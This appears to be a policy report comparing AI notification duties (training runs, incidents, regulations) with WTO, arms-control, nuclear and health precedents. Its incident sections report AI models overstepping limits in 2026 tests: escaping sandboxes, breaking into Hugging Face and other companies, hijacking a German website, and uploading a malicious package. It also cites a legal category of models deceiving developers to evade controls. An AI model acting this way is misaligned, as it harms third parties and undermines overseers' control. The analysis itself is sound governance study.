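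The largest gap in the EU rule is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Uuk, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, notes that the case was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

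A company that trains a huge model without planning to sell it might therefore argue that it has nothing to notify. But the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including internal processes that are essential for providing a service to others. Still, the duty depends partly on what the company intends to do with the model, which outsiders cannot see. The WTO rules have the same weakness where a government must judge whether its own measure might affect trade.

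American state laws go a little further on this point. According to Huxiu, California counts retraining towards a model's total compute, and an Illinois law lists both development and deployment as triggers. But their main disclosure duties still begin only when a company deploys a model.

### How others could find an undeclared run

Counter-notification at the WTO is slow and expensive, and the committee that receives it cannot rule on the facts. The EU has a more effective version for AI models. If the Commission learns of a model that a company should have notified, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may need to be designated (Recital 113 of the AI Act, in DATUREX's copy). Designation applies the stricter rules without the company's cooperation, so a company gains little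 by staying silent once someone has noticed its model.

The panel can assess models it can use or read about. For a model that exists only inside a company, it needs other evidence, and the usual suggestions are chips and electricity. The table gives estimates of how much of each a run would need if it lasted 100 days on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that speed, and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

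| Training run (operations) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A run of 10^27 operations needs as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces, and a company could not easily hide the data centre. A run at the EU threshold would take up only a small part of a large data centre, and the hardware for a run at the bottom of the draft treaty's range would fit under a desk. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so these requirements will fall.

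Even at the top of the range, electricity data shows only that a company has the capacity for a run, since the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions. Detecting the run itself would take records from the chips or the cloud company, or an inspector on site. The AI Act's strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and the open letter that Uuk describes asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including companies' figures on compute. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*.

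Employees may be the best source for runs that leave little trace. A large run involves many engineers, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel for people who work with AI companies. Subsidies have fewer potential whistleblowers, since the officials and firms involved usually want the money to continue. But whistleblowers are most useful where the law protects them, and an engineer in a state that had secretly ordered a run would face far greater risks for reporting it to foreigners.

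Intelligence agencies might detect another country's training run through satellites, chip smuggling investigations or spies. A government would hesitate to put such evidence in a public filing, because doing so could reveal how it had detected the run. The US counter-notifications against China avoided this problem because they drew on published Chinese documents and trade investigations.

### Confidential declarations

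WTO notifications are public, so Downes could compare EU food laws with EU notifications, and exporters can warn their governments about draft rules. Under the draft treaty, the agency would keep declarations confidential unless it decided that a run broke the rules. It would then give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves.

Secrecy would make states more willing to report, and would let a government pass on intelligence about a neighbour without making it public. But researchers and rival governments could not check whether a declaration was complete, so the agency would have to do all the checking. The WTO Secretariat has no power to do this, and the EU's AI Office has the power but few staff for it.

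The agency could keep the contents of notifications secret and still publish each state's number of declared runs once a year, along with nil notifications from states that had none. If a country with several large AI companies had declared one run, other governments could see that and ask why. Its government would find that question harder to ignore than one about an unpublished list. Yearly totals would reveal much less than advance notice of a particular run.

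### Missile launches and biological research

Arms control offers two precedents with very different records. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. Neither government publishes a submission rate, but each has satellites that can detect the other's launches, so a missing notice would be easy to spot. It would also be dangerous, because the other side might mistake a test for an attack.

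The notices reveal little that the launch itself would not show, so both governments have strong reasons to send them, and there are only two parties to keep track of. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 has well over a hundred members and a weaker record. The United States sent no launch notices under it in the early years, and Russia suspended its notices in 2008.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have been expected to submit a yearly report on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks. For most of that time fewer than half did so, and the share rose to somewhat more than half only in the early 2020s. The submission rate is close to that for WTO subsidy reports, although the subject is far more serious.

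The reports also left out the most important information. The Soviet Union took part in the early rounds while running a vast secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Outsiders could not have detected the programme from the Soviet reports, and satellite images could not distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant.

Training runs could resemble either precedent, depending largely on the threshold for declaring them. Other states would probably notice the data centre behind a run of 10^27 operations, so a state would gain little by leaving it out of a declaration. They would have almost no chance of noticing a run of 10^22 or 10^24, so a duty to declare these without inspections would depend on trust, as the biological reports do. A high threshold would leave out smaller runs that may still be dangerous, and there will be more such runs as training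 methods improve. Negotiators who want a low threshold will need inspectors, or records from the chips, before they can expect the declarations to be complete.

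## What the record predicts for notifying AI incidents

A company knows about a training run before it starts, but it may learn of an incident months after it happened, or never. Several laws already require AI companies to report incidents to a government, but only the EU's law also requires governments to pass those reports on, and only within the EU.

### The duties in December 2026

| Duty to report | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine | In effect |
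|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incidents involving the largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, or the AI Office in some cases | Set by each member state | In practice, 2027–2028 |
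| California's SB 53: critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police and rescue agencies in the urgent cases | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |

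The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so only the Act's vaguer wording applies to it.

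Companies report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to national authorities (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). If one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the AI Office will receive the reports instead (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), so few companies will have anything to report under this duty for at least another year.

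California's definition is much narrower. It covers four kinds of event, as summarised in part by Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025):

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
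- A company loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but New York kept a shorter deadline. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). China, by contrast, requires generative AI providers that find illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).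 A Chinese company may therefore have to report a banned political text that would not interest regulators in California.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to make such reports comparable. Using it is voluntary, but anyone who does must fill in seven of its 29 items of information about an incident. The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news reports. The European Commission has said it wants the EU's reporting rules to align with both.

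Very little of this information has to cross a border, so the second step of the reporting chain, from state to state, hardly exists for AI incidents. National authorities in the EU must tell the Commission at once about serious incidents, mainly those involving high-risk systems. California may share a company's report with the US federal government but does not have to. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI asks its parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", with no trigger or deadline. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities with each other.

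### The test escapes of 2026

In 2026, several AI models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases are early evidence of what companies report and when.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | How others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Tests in June and July | Hugging Face saw the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own tests | OpenAI published on 21 July |
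| OpenAI agents take over a German website | May | Unclear | Reuters reported it in September |
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic published in September |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online in a UK government test | Unclear | UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | The institute reported it on 4 August |

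Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the Indian Express reported Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open through a misconfiguration. In one case described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and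 the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

Almost all of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. Even if the earliest of the three incidents happened on the last day of April, Anthropic took 85 days to discover it, three more to contact the victims and another three to publish. The legal deadlines start only when a company discovers the incident or, in New York, when it determines that a reportable incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Counting from discovery on 24 July, a report would have been due on 27 July under New York's 72-hour limit, on 29 July under the code's five-day limit, and on 8 August in California. A company that did not look for incidents until December could still have reported on time under all of these rules.

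Probably none of these laws required the disclosures. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was killed or injured, and the models were in an evaluation. Mission Local also reported that California's law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases or the German website. New York's law was not yet in force, and in the EU the exemption for testing before release made it unclear whether a report was required.

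In its July account, Anthropic describes contacting its testing partner, the victims and the software registry but mentions no report to a government. Companies may have reported to the AI Office in confidence. But the Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about safety incidents, so any reports it had received were evidently incomplete.

The takeover of a German website is the clearest case for a duty between states to notify each other. An American company's agents took over the site in May, and the public learned of it from journalists about four months later. Even if an American official had known, no law would have required the United States to tell Germany.

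### Why a low count would prove little

Incident reports resemble notifications of food-safety and product rules more than subsidy reports, because nobody outside the companies knows how many are due. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the Office of Emergency Services has received no reports, that could mean that no company has had a critical safety incident, or that none has reported one.

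A ministry knows which rules it has drafted, but a company may not know how many AI incidents it has had. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found no other case as serious. Few companies are likely to have searched as thoroughly.

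A count of reports can therefore make careful companies look less safe. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year. One searches all its records, finds eight and reports them. The other checks a small sample, finds one and reports that. Both have reported everything they know about, but the second looks eight times safer. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking each company how many records it searched and how. Anthropic gave similar information when it published its totals.

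Victims will catch some incidents that companies miss, but not reliably. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, according to the broadcaster KQED. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, and no trading partner had complained about the unnotified EU food measures in Downes's audit. A victim that does notice an intrusion may also have no way to tell that an AI model carried it out, or whose model it was.

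### Definitions and self-incrimination

Companies have as much room to judge whether an event is an incident as governments have to judge whether a measure is a subsidy, and a company's description of an event can change. In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

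If a law had required a report whenever a company "lost control" of its model, the July description would have implied that no report was due, and the September one might have implied that a report was late. A duty to report would work better if it were triggered by something a company can observe in its records, such as a model gaining access to a computer system without the owner's permission. The company could explain why the model did so in a follow-up report. The EU's code of practice already allows for this, with an initial report, regular updates and a final report after the incident is resolved.

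California is likely to widen its definition. After the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the governor's office published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments. None of them is known to have required a report under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

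A wider definition will bring in more events that companies would rather not describe. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, opened an investigation after OpenAI's disclosure. The law's maximum fine, which O'Melveny gives as $1 million per violation, may be too small to outweigh the risks of reporting. If reporting an incident would cost a company 5 million, in dollars or euros, in legal fees and lost customers, the California fine for not reporting would be smaller even if the company were certain to be caught. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A 1% chance of that fine is an expected €6 million, which is more than reporting would cost.

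Legislators can also reduce the exposure. Companies in New York can state in a report which parts of an incident were outside their control, according to Berman and Oberfield. This resembles the SCM Agreement's provision that notifying a subsidy does not prejudge its legality, which has reassured few governments. US pilots have stronger protection. Since 1976 they have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless they involve accidents or crimes.

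Secrecy is the other common protection. The public cannot obtain SB 53 reports through records requests, and companies may redact what they call trade secrets even in the versions legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary. Outsiders will then have a count, but they can check it against known incidents only if the summary describes each case.

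The 2026 disclosures were more forthcoming than the WTO record would suggest. Anthropic reported break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed. It began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and urged other companies to do the same. Karlas and Parízek found that governments report less when others are silent, and here one disclosure seems to have prompted the next. But the table includes only companies that disclosed something, so it doesn't show how many kept quiet. OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

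### The nuclear accident convention

Two older duties run from state to state. Both grew out of an event that a government was slow to disclose.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the radiation, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October 1986. Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and then keep supplying information. Each state names a contact point available around the clock.

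The duty to notify nuclear accidents applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. So few accidents qualify that the share reported would mean little, but one case shows what can happen when a government stays silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues later used the readings to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, most probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied it. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

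Other states can detect a nuclear accident by its radiation and a missile launch by satellite, so they can tell when a notification is missing. An AI incident leaves no comparable trace that a neighbouring state can measure. The evidence is usually in the logs of the company that ran the model, with some in the victims' systems. An AI convention that copied the nuclear text would therefore require notification in the same narrow set of cases, but without the monitoring stations that make it risky for a state not to notify.

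### Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations are a closer match because outbreaks, like AI incidents, can go unrecognised for weeks. The regulations bind nearly every country. A government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency.

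Until governments revised them in 2005, the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in November 2002, China had no duty to report it under those rules, and the first official report reached the WHO about three months later. California's law had the same weakness in 2026, because its list of reportable incidents did not include the kind that occurred.

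The revised regulations replaced the list with four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. Two yes answers make the event notifiable, and a few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. A similar test would have required notification of the software package that Claude uploaded, even though nobody was hurt, because the event was unusual and anyone in the world could have downloaded the package.

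Broad questions about what to notify leave room for disagreement. In 2009 Thomas Haustein and colleagues sent ten invented events to the national offices that report to the WHO, and 74% of the offices replied. Most offices considered six of the events notifiable, typically with 80% agreement, and they were almost evenly split on the other four. They identified most of the events that an expert panel considered notifiable, but often wanted to report events that the panel did not. When governments are unsure whether a subsidy is notifiable, they seem to lean toward not reporting it. The difference may be because health officials, like food-safety officials, benefit from each other's warnings, but it may also be because reporting an invented outbreak could not hurt a country's trade.

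Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) studied outbreaks that the WHO publicised between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The improvement was gradual and began long before the revised regulations took effect in 2007, so the regulations cannot explain all of it. These figures do not measure compliance with the 24-hour rule, because the 24 hours start only after a government has assessed the event. As in Anthropic's case, most of the delay came before discovery.

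Aaron Bochner and colleagues later studied the first step of the chain, from the people who spot an outbreak to the responsible health authority, in 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Local staff detected 54% of the events within seven days, and reports of 71% reached the authority within a day of detection. Poorer countries can evidently report fast when the step is clear and the agency receiving the report also acts on it.

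AI incidents may test poorer countries' capacity in a way that training runs do not, because a model can break into a hospital's computers in any country. Many governments have no agency that could examine the intrusion and establish that an AI model was responsible, so they would depend on a report from the developer's state.

### What the WHO can do without a notification

The WHO may collect reports from sources other than governments, such as news sites, doctors and laboratories, and then ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk justifies it. The WHO has long estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. Governments must also tell the WHO about risks they notice outside their territory,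 for instance when a traveller arrives with a dangerous infection.

The WHO used these powers at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the Wuhan health authority's website, and a disease-alert service run by volunteers carried a report the same day. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. These sources alerted the WHO to the outbreak, but they could not supply what only Chinese officials knew, such as how easily the virus spread between people.

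The WTO Secretariat has no power to follow up on a news report, which is one reason missing notifications of food-safety rules can go unnoticed for years. An AI incident body could have that power from the start, and the OECD's monitor already collects news reports. The body could also require reports from both the victim's state and the developer's. Germany might then have reported the hijacked website, and the body could have asked the United States whether any AI company had been running tests at the time.

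Asking a government about an AI incident is useful only if someone has to give it the information. The United States could reply that it did not know, because no general federal law requires companies to report AI incidents, and California receives reports of only the few that meet its definition. A duty on states to notify each other therefore needs a duty on companies to report to their governments, with a definition of an incident that is at least as wide.

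### When honest reporting is punished

The health regulations also show how other governments can undermine a duty to report. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its exports and tourists stayed away, which cost it about $770 million by a widely cited estimate. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, dozens of countries barred travellers from West Africa against the WHO's advice.

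In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government promptly told the WHO. Within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The Netherlands later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the bans hit the country that had looked hardest for variants but spared others where it was already spreading. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for its skill in detecting variants.

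The regulations are meant to prevent this. A government that goes beyond the WHO's advice needs a scientific reason, and must explain its measures if they significantly disrupt travel or trade. But the WHO cannot penalise a government that ignores these requirements.

The AI equivalent would be a ban on the model. If the United States reported that an American model had broken into foreign systems, other governments might block it from their markets, and a rival state whose developers had searched less carefully would gain the customers. The states with the most incidents to report would be those with the most AI exports to lose. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing that governments may restrict a model after a notified incident only as far as the danger requires, but may go further if the developer's state knew of the incident and hid it. The EU and US proposals to treat notified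 trade measures better than unnotified ones rest on the same idea.

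## What the record predicts for notifying AI regulations

Governments usually publish draft AI laws at home anyway, so sending the drafts to other governments reveals little, whereas reporting an AI incident may drive customers away from their companies. WTO members already have to share drafts of some AI rules, because the TBT Agreement covers any mandatory product rule that may significantly affect trade.

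### The AI rules that governments have notified

Few TBT notifications are about AI itself. The WTO counted three in the year to September 2025, about 0.1% of new TBT notifications. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) describes such notifications as "still limited" and cites one each from China, the EU and Kenya.

Members have notified many more measures on subjects close to AI. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) estimates that by June 2025 they had notified over 500 measures on digital products, such as drones, self-driving vehicles and medical software. The figure is approximate because Azevedo sorted 3,859 search results by hand. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023) counts around 80 notifications on cybersecurity, 65% of them since 2020.

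These notifications also come from different governments. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo 2024) lists the United States, Brazil, the EU, China, Mexico, Malaysia, South Korea and Japan among the most active. The list includes none of the East African members that file the most TBT notifications overall.

Counts of trade concerns can mislead. The WTO's announcement of its 2025 report, reprinted by eTrade for all, mentions 80 trade concerns that "focused on AI". The report itself attributes at least 71 to goods such as chips, gallium and germanium, and six to digital services, so few can be about how an AI system must behave. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) used a narrower test that excluded concerns about purely physical features, and found 47 in the TBT Committee by summer 2025.

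### Questions about the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the best-documented case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 11 November 2021 | The EU notifies the draft to the TBT Committee |
| March 2022 | China raises a trade concern |
| November 2022 and 2023 | China raises further points |
| December 2023 | EU lawmakers agree the final content |
| July 2024 | The Act becomes law |

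The EU took almost seven months to notify its proposal, but other governments still had more than two and a half years to comment before it became law.

China asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to drop regulators' power to demand source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's, and that regulators would have to give reasons before seeing any code. China later questioned the checks that companies must complete and the size of the penalties. It stopped asking for a new definition, and the final one remained broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU clarified its rules for others but adopted little of their input. Azevedo also found the committee's discussions superficial, though governments settle some points bilaterally without a public record.

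The Act's most important rules for frontier AI came after the notification. The 2021 draft had no rules on general-purpose models, and lawmakers agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, 25 months after the EU had notified the draft. The TBT Committee recommends a revised notification when a government substantially rewrites a draft, but Azevedo mentions only the original notification. If the EU sent no revision, other governments learned from the news about the Act's duty to notify training runs. An AI agreement should therefore require a second notification when a draft gains major new obligations.

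### One driving model, sold three ways

The TBT Agreement covers goods. Services fall under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has weaker reporting duties.

Suppose a country requires any AI model that drives a car to stop for pedestrians in 999 of 1,000 test runs, and a foreign company sells one such model in three ways.

| How the company sells the model | Legal category | What the government must notify |
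|---|---|---|
| Installed in cars that it exports | Good | The draft rule, with time for comments |
| Running in a foreign data centre that steers cars for a monthly fee | Service | The adopted rule, at least once a year, if it has promised to open that service sector |
| As a file that local garages download and install | Disputed | Depends on whether the file counts as a good or a service |

The danger to pedestrians is the same in all three cases. A government that applies one rule to all of them could notify it under the TBT Agreement, as the EU did. According to Locks, the EU's notification covered AI systems "embedded or not" in physical products. A government that regulated only the remote service could adopt its rule before reporting it, or not report it at all.

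Rules on chatbots mostly fall in the second row, where the record is poor. According to the WTO, members sent the services council 811 transparency notifications in the thirty years to July 2025, 90 of them on digital regulation. They sent more than five times that total in TBT notifications in 2024 alone. In the service sectors that use AI most, only 43% of members have made even a partial promise to open their markets, so most would have no duty to notify.

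Even for goods, the duty's limits are unclear. It covers rules on production methods only if the methods are "related" to a product's characteristics, and the Appellate Body required a sufficient link between the two in a case about seal products. Many AI safety rules concern how a developer tests a model, documents it or manages risk, so a government could argue that the link is too weak for the duty to apply.

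A later panel interpreted "product characteristic" more broadly, to include a biofuel's status as "renewable". Azevedo suggests that an AI system's risk category might also qualify, but no WTO dispute has yet tested an AI rule.

### AI rules that the duty misses

No one seems to have checked a country's AI rules against its WTO notifications, as Downes did for EU food law, so it is hard to say which missing notifications were violations. Many of the most important AI rules probably never had to be notified under the TBT Agreement.

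| Rule | Why the TBT duty probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI services | They regulate services |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | They regulate how developers manage and report risk |
| President Biden's 2023 reporting duty for training runs | It required information from companies and set no product characteristics |
| A 2025 US order on the AI models that federal agencies may buy | The agreement excludes governments' own purchasing |
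| The White House accord of September 2026 | Companies made the commitments voluntarily |

The two state laws fall outside the duty to notify because they set no product characteristics. State laws are not exempt as such, since members must notify state product rules too.

The accord may turn out to be the most important American entry in the table. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These commitments could change how American companies build AI more than most notified laws do, yet other governments have no right to advance notice of them or to comment on them.

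Governments also disagree about whether a measure is voluntary and whether the agreement covers it. Lachmann describes a US complaint that a formally voluntary Chinese draft standard on vehicle cybersecurity would be mandatory in practice. Russia argued that its requirement to install Russian software on devices was not a technical regulation. China once said that it had notified a regulation only "to show good will" and that questions about cross-border data transfers fell outside the agreement. A government can thus notify a rule and still refuse to discuss it.

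National security is a fairly weak excuse for not notifying a regulation. India claimed that some of its telecommunications rules fell outside the agreement because they served national security. The United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a technical regulation, so a security rule is still covered. A government may still withhold information it considers essential to its security, and other governments are unlikely to learn of classified rules on military AI.

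Lachmann found no recent objections that digital matters fall outside the agreement, and the EU did not make that argument when China questioned its AI Act. But only a few governments have had to answer such concerns, so this is weak evidence that the agreement's scope has expanded.

### Why governments will probably keep this duty best

Of the three AI duties, this one should have the highest compliance. In the decision rule from the discussion of motives, e is small because the text is already public, and c is small because officials need only fill in a form and attach the text. Some governments may also benefit from notifying. Lachmann describes AI regulation as a status symbol for governments that see themselves as global powers, and such governments have reason to advertise their laws.

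Capacity should also matter less than it does for subsidies. Azevedo cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that only 39 of 114 countries passed any AI-related law between 2016 and 2024. A small government with two trade officials is less likely to have an AI law to report. If it has one, a single ministry probably wrote it, and nobody has to collect figures from the provinces.

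Unnotified AI regulations are easy to detect because other organizations already list AI policy measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* logs measures by date, issuer and policy area. The OECD's database held over 1,000 AI policy initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU by June 2024, according to Azevedo's 2024 paper. Food-safety rules have no comparable worldwide list.

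With two lists, a rough estimate becomes possible. Suppose governments notify 40 AI rules in a year, a tracker finds 50, and 32 rules are on both lists. Governments notified 32 of the tracker's 50, or 64%. If the two lists are independent, the same share should hold for all AI rules, including those on neither list:

estimated total = 40 ÷ 0.64 = about 63 rules

The lists would not be fully independent, because a well-known law is likely to be on both and an obscure ministry circular on neither, so the estimate would probably understate the total and overstate the share notified. It would still be much better than a count of notifications alone.

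The gaps in notification will probably be in rules that governments do not publish, such as informal instructions to companies, private agreements on testing, and rules for intelligence agencies. Governments may also be slow to report that they have weakened a rule. Article 2.9 of the TBT Agreement applies to proposed regulations and does not expressly require notice of a repeal. But a repeal can matter more for safety than a new law, and a register that recorded only new rules would have missed President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order on training runs.

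### What trade officials look for

Governments comment on TBT notifications mainly to protect their exporters. They may ask whether a rule discriminates against foreign products or restricts trade more than necessary, but the procedure does not call for comments on whether the rule is strict enough to prevent harm. China's main requests on the AI Act would have narrowed it or reduced what regulators could inspect. A country with no AI rules has nothing to notify, so it faces no questions.

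Trade officials also focus on measures that affect a lot of trade. A preliminary Secretariat study that Locks cites found that the average cybersecurity concern affected $159 billion of imports. A weak safety rule in a small market would not attract that kind of attention.

The same few governments ask most of the questions. The table gives Lachmann's count of digital concerns in the TBT Committee. Several members can raise the same concern, so the last column adds up to more than 47.

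| Member | Concerns about its own measures | Concerns it raised |
|---|---|---|
| China | 19 | 21 |
| European Union | 16 | 18 |
| United States | 3 | 25 |
| Japan | 0 | 17 |

China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one of the 47. The United States rarely had to defend its own measures, which Lachmann links to its preference for leaving digital markets to companies. A duty to notify regulations likewise reveals most about governments that regulate most and little about a government that relies on informal arrangements.

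Some discussions have stalled. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised concerns about China's cybersecurity law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times, often repeating earlier statements. The committee also has little time for any one rule. It discussed 79 trade concerns at its four-day meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO.

International standards create a further gap, because members need not notify product rules that follow them. The joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on 47 more, according to Azevedo. As governments adopt these standards, they will have to notify fewer AI rules. This will affect poorer countries most, since only 38% of participants in the committee's work come from developing economies, by the WTO's count.

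### The case for using the TBT system

The TBT system already has 166 members, a standard form, an office in each member to answer questions, and a public database. Few AI forums have as many members. Until 2024, 118 economies took part in no intergovernmental discussions on AI governance, according to a UN advisory body that the WTO cites. Only 2% of trade agreements mention AI explicitly.

Azevedo's 2024 paper argues that governments should find out what existing rules can do before writing new ones, because AI governance already has many overlapping layers. The committee has begun to adapt, holding sessions on AI in 2023 and 2025. Its new guidelines on voluntary information sharing could also cover AI rules that members need not notify, and using them would require no treaty change.

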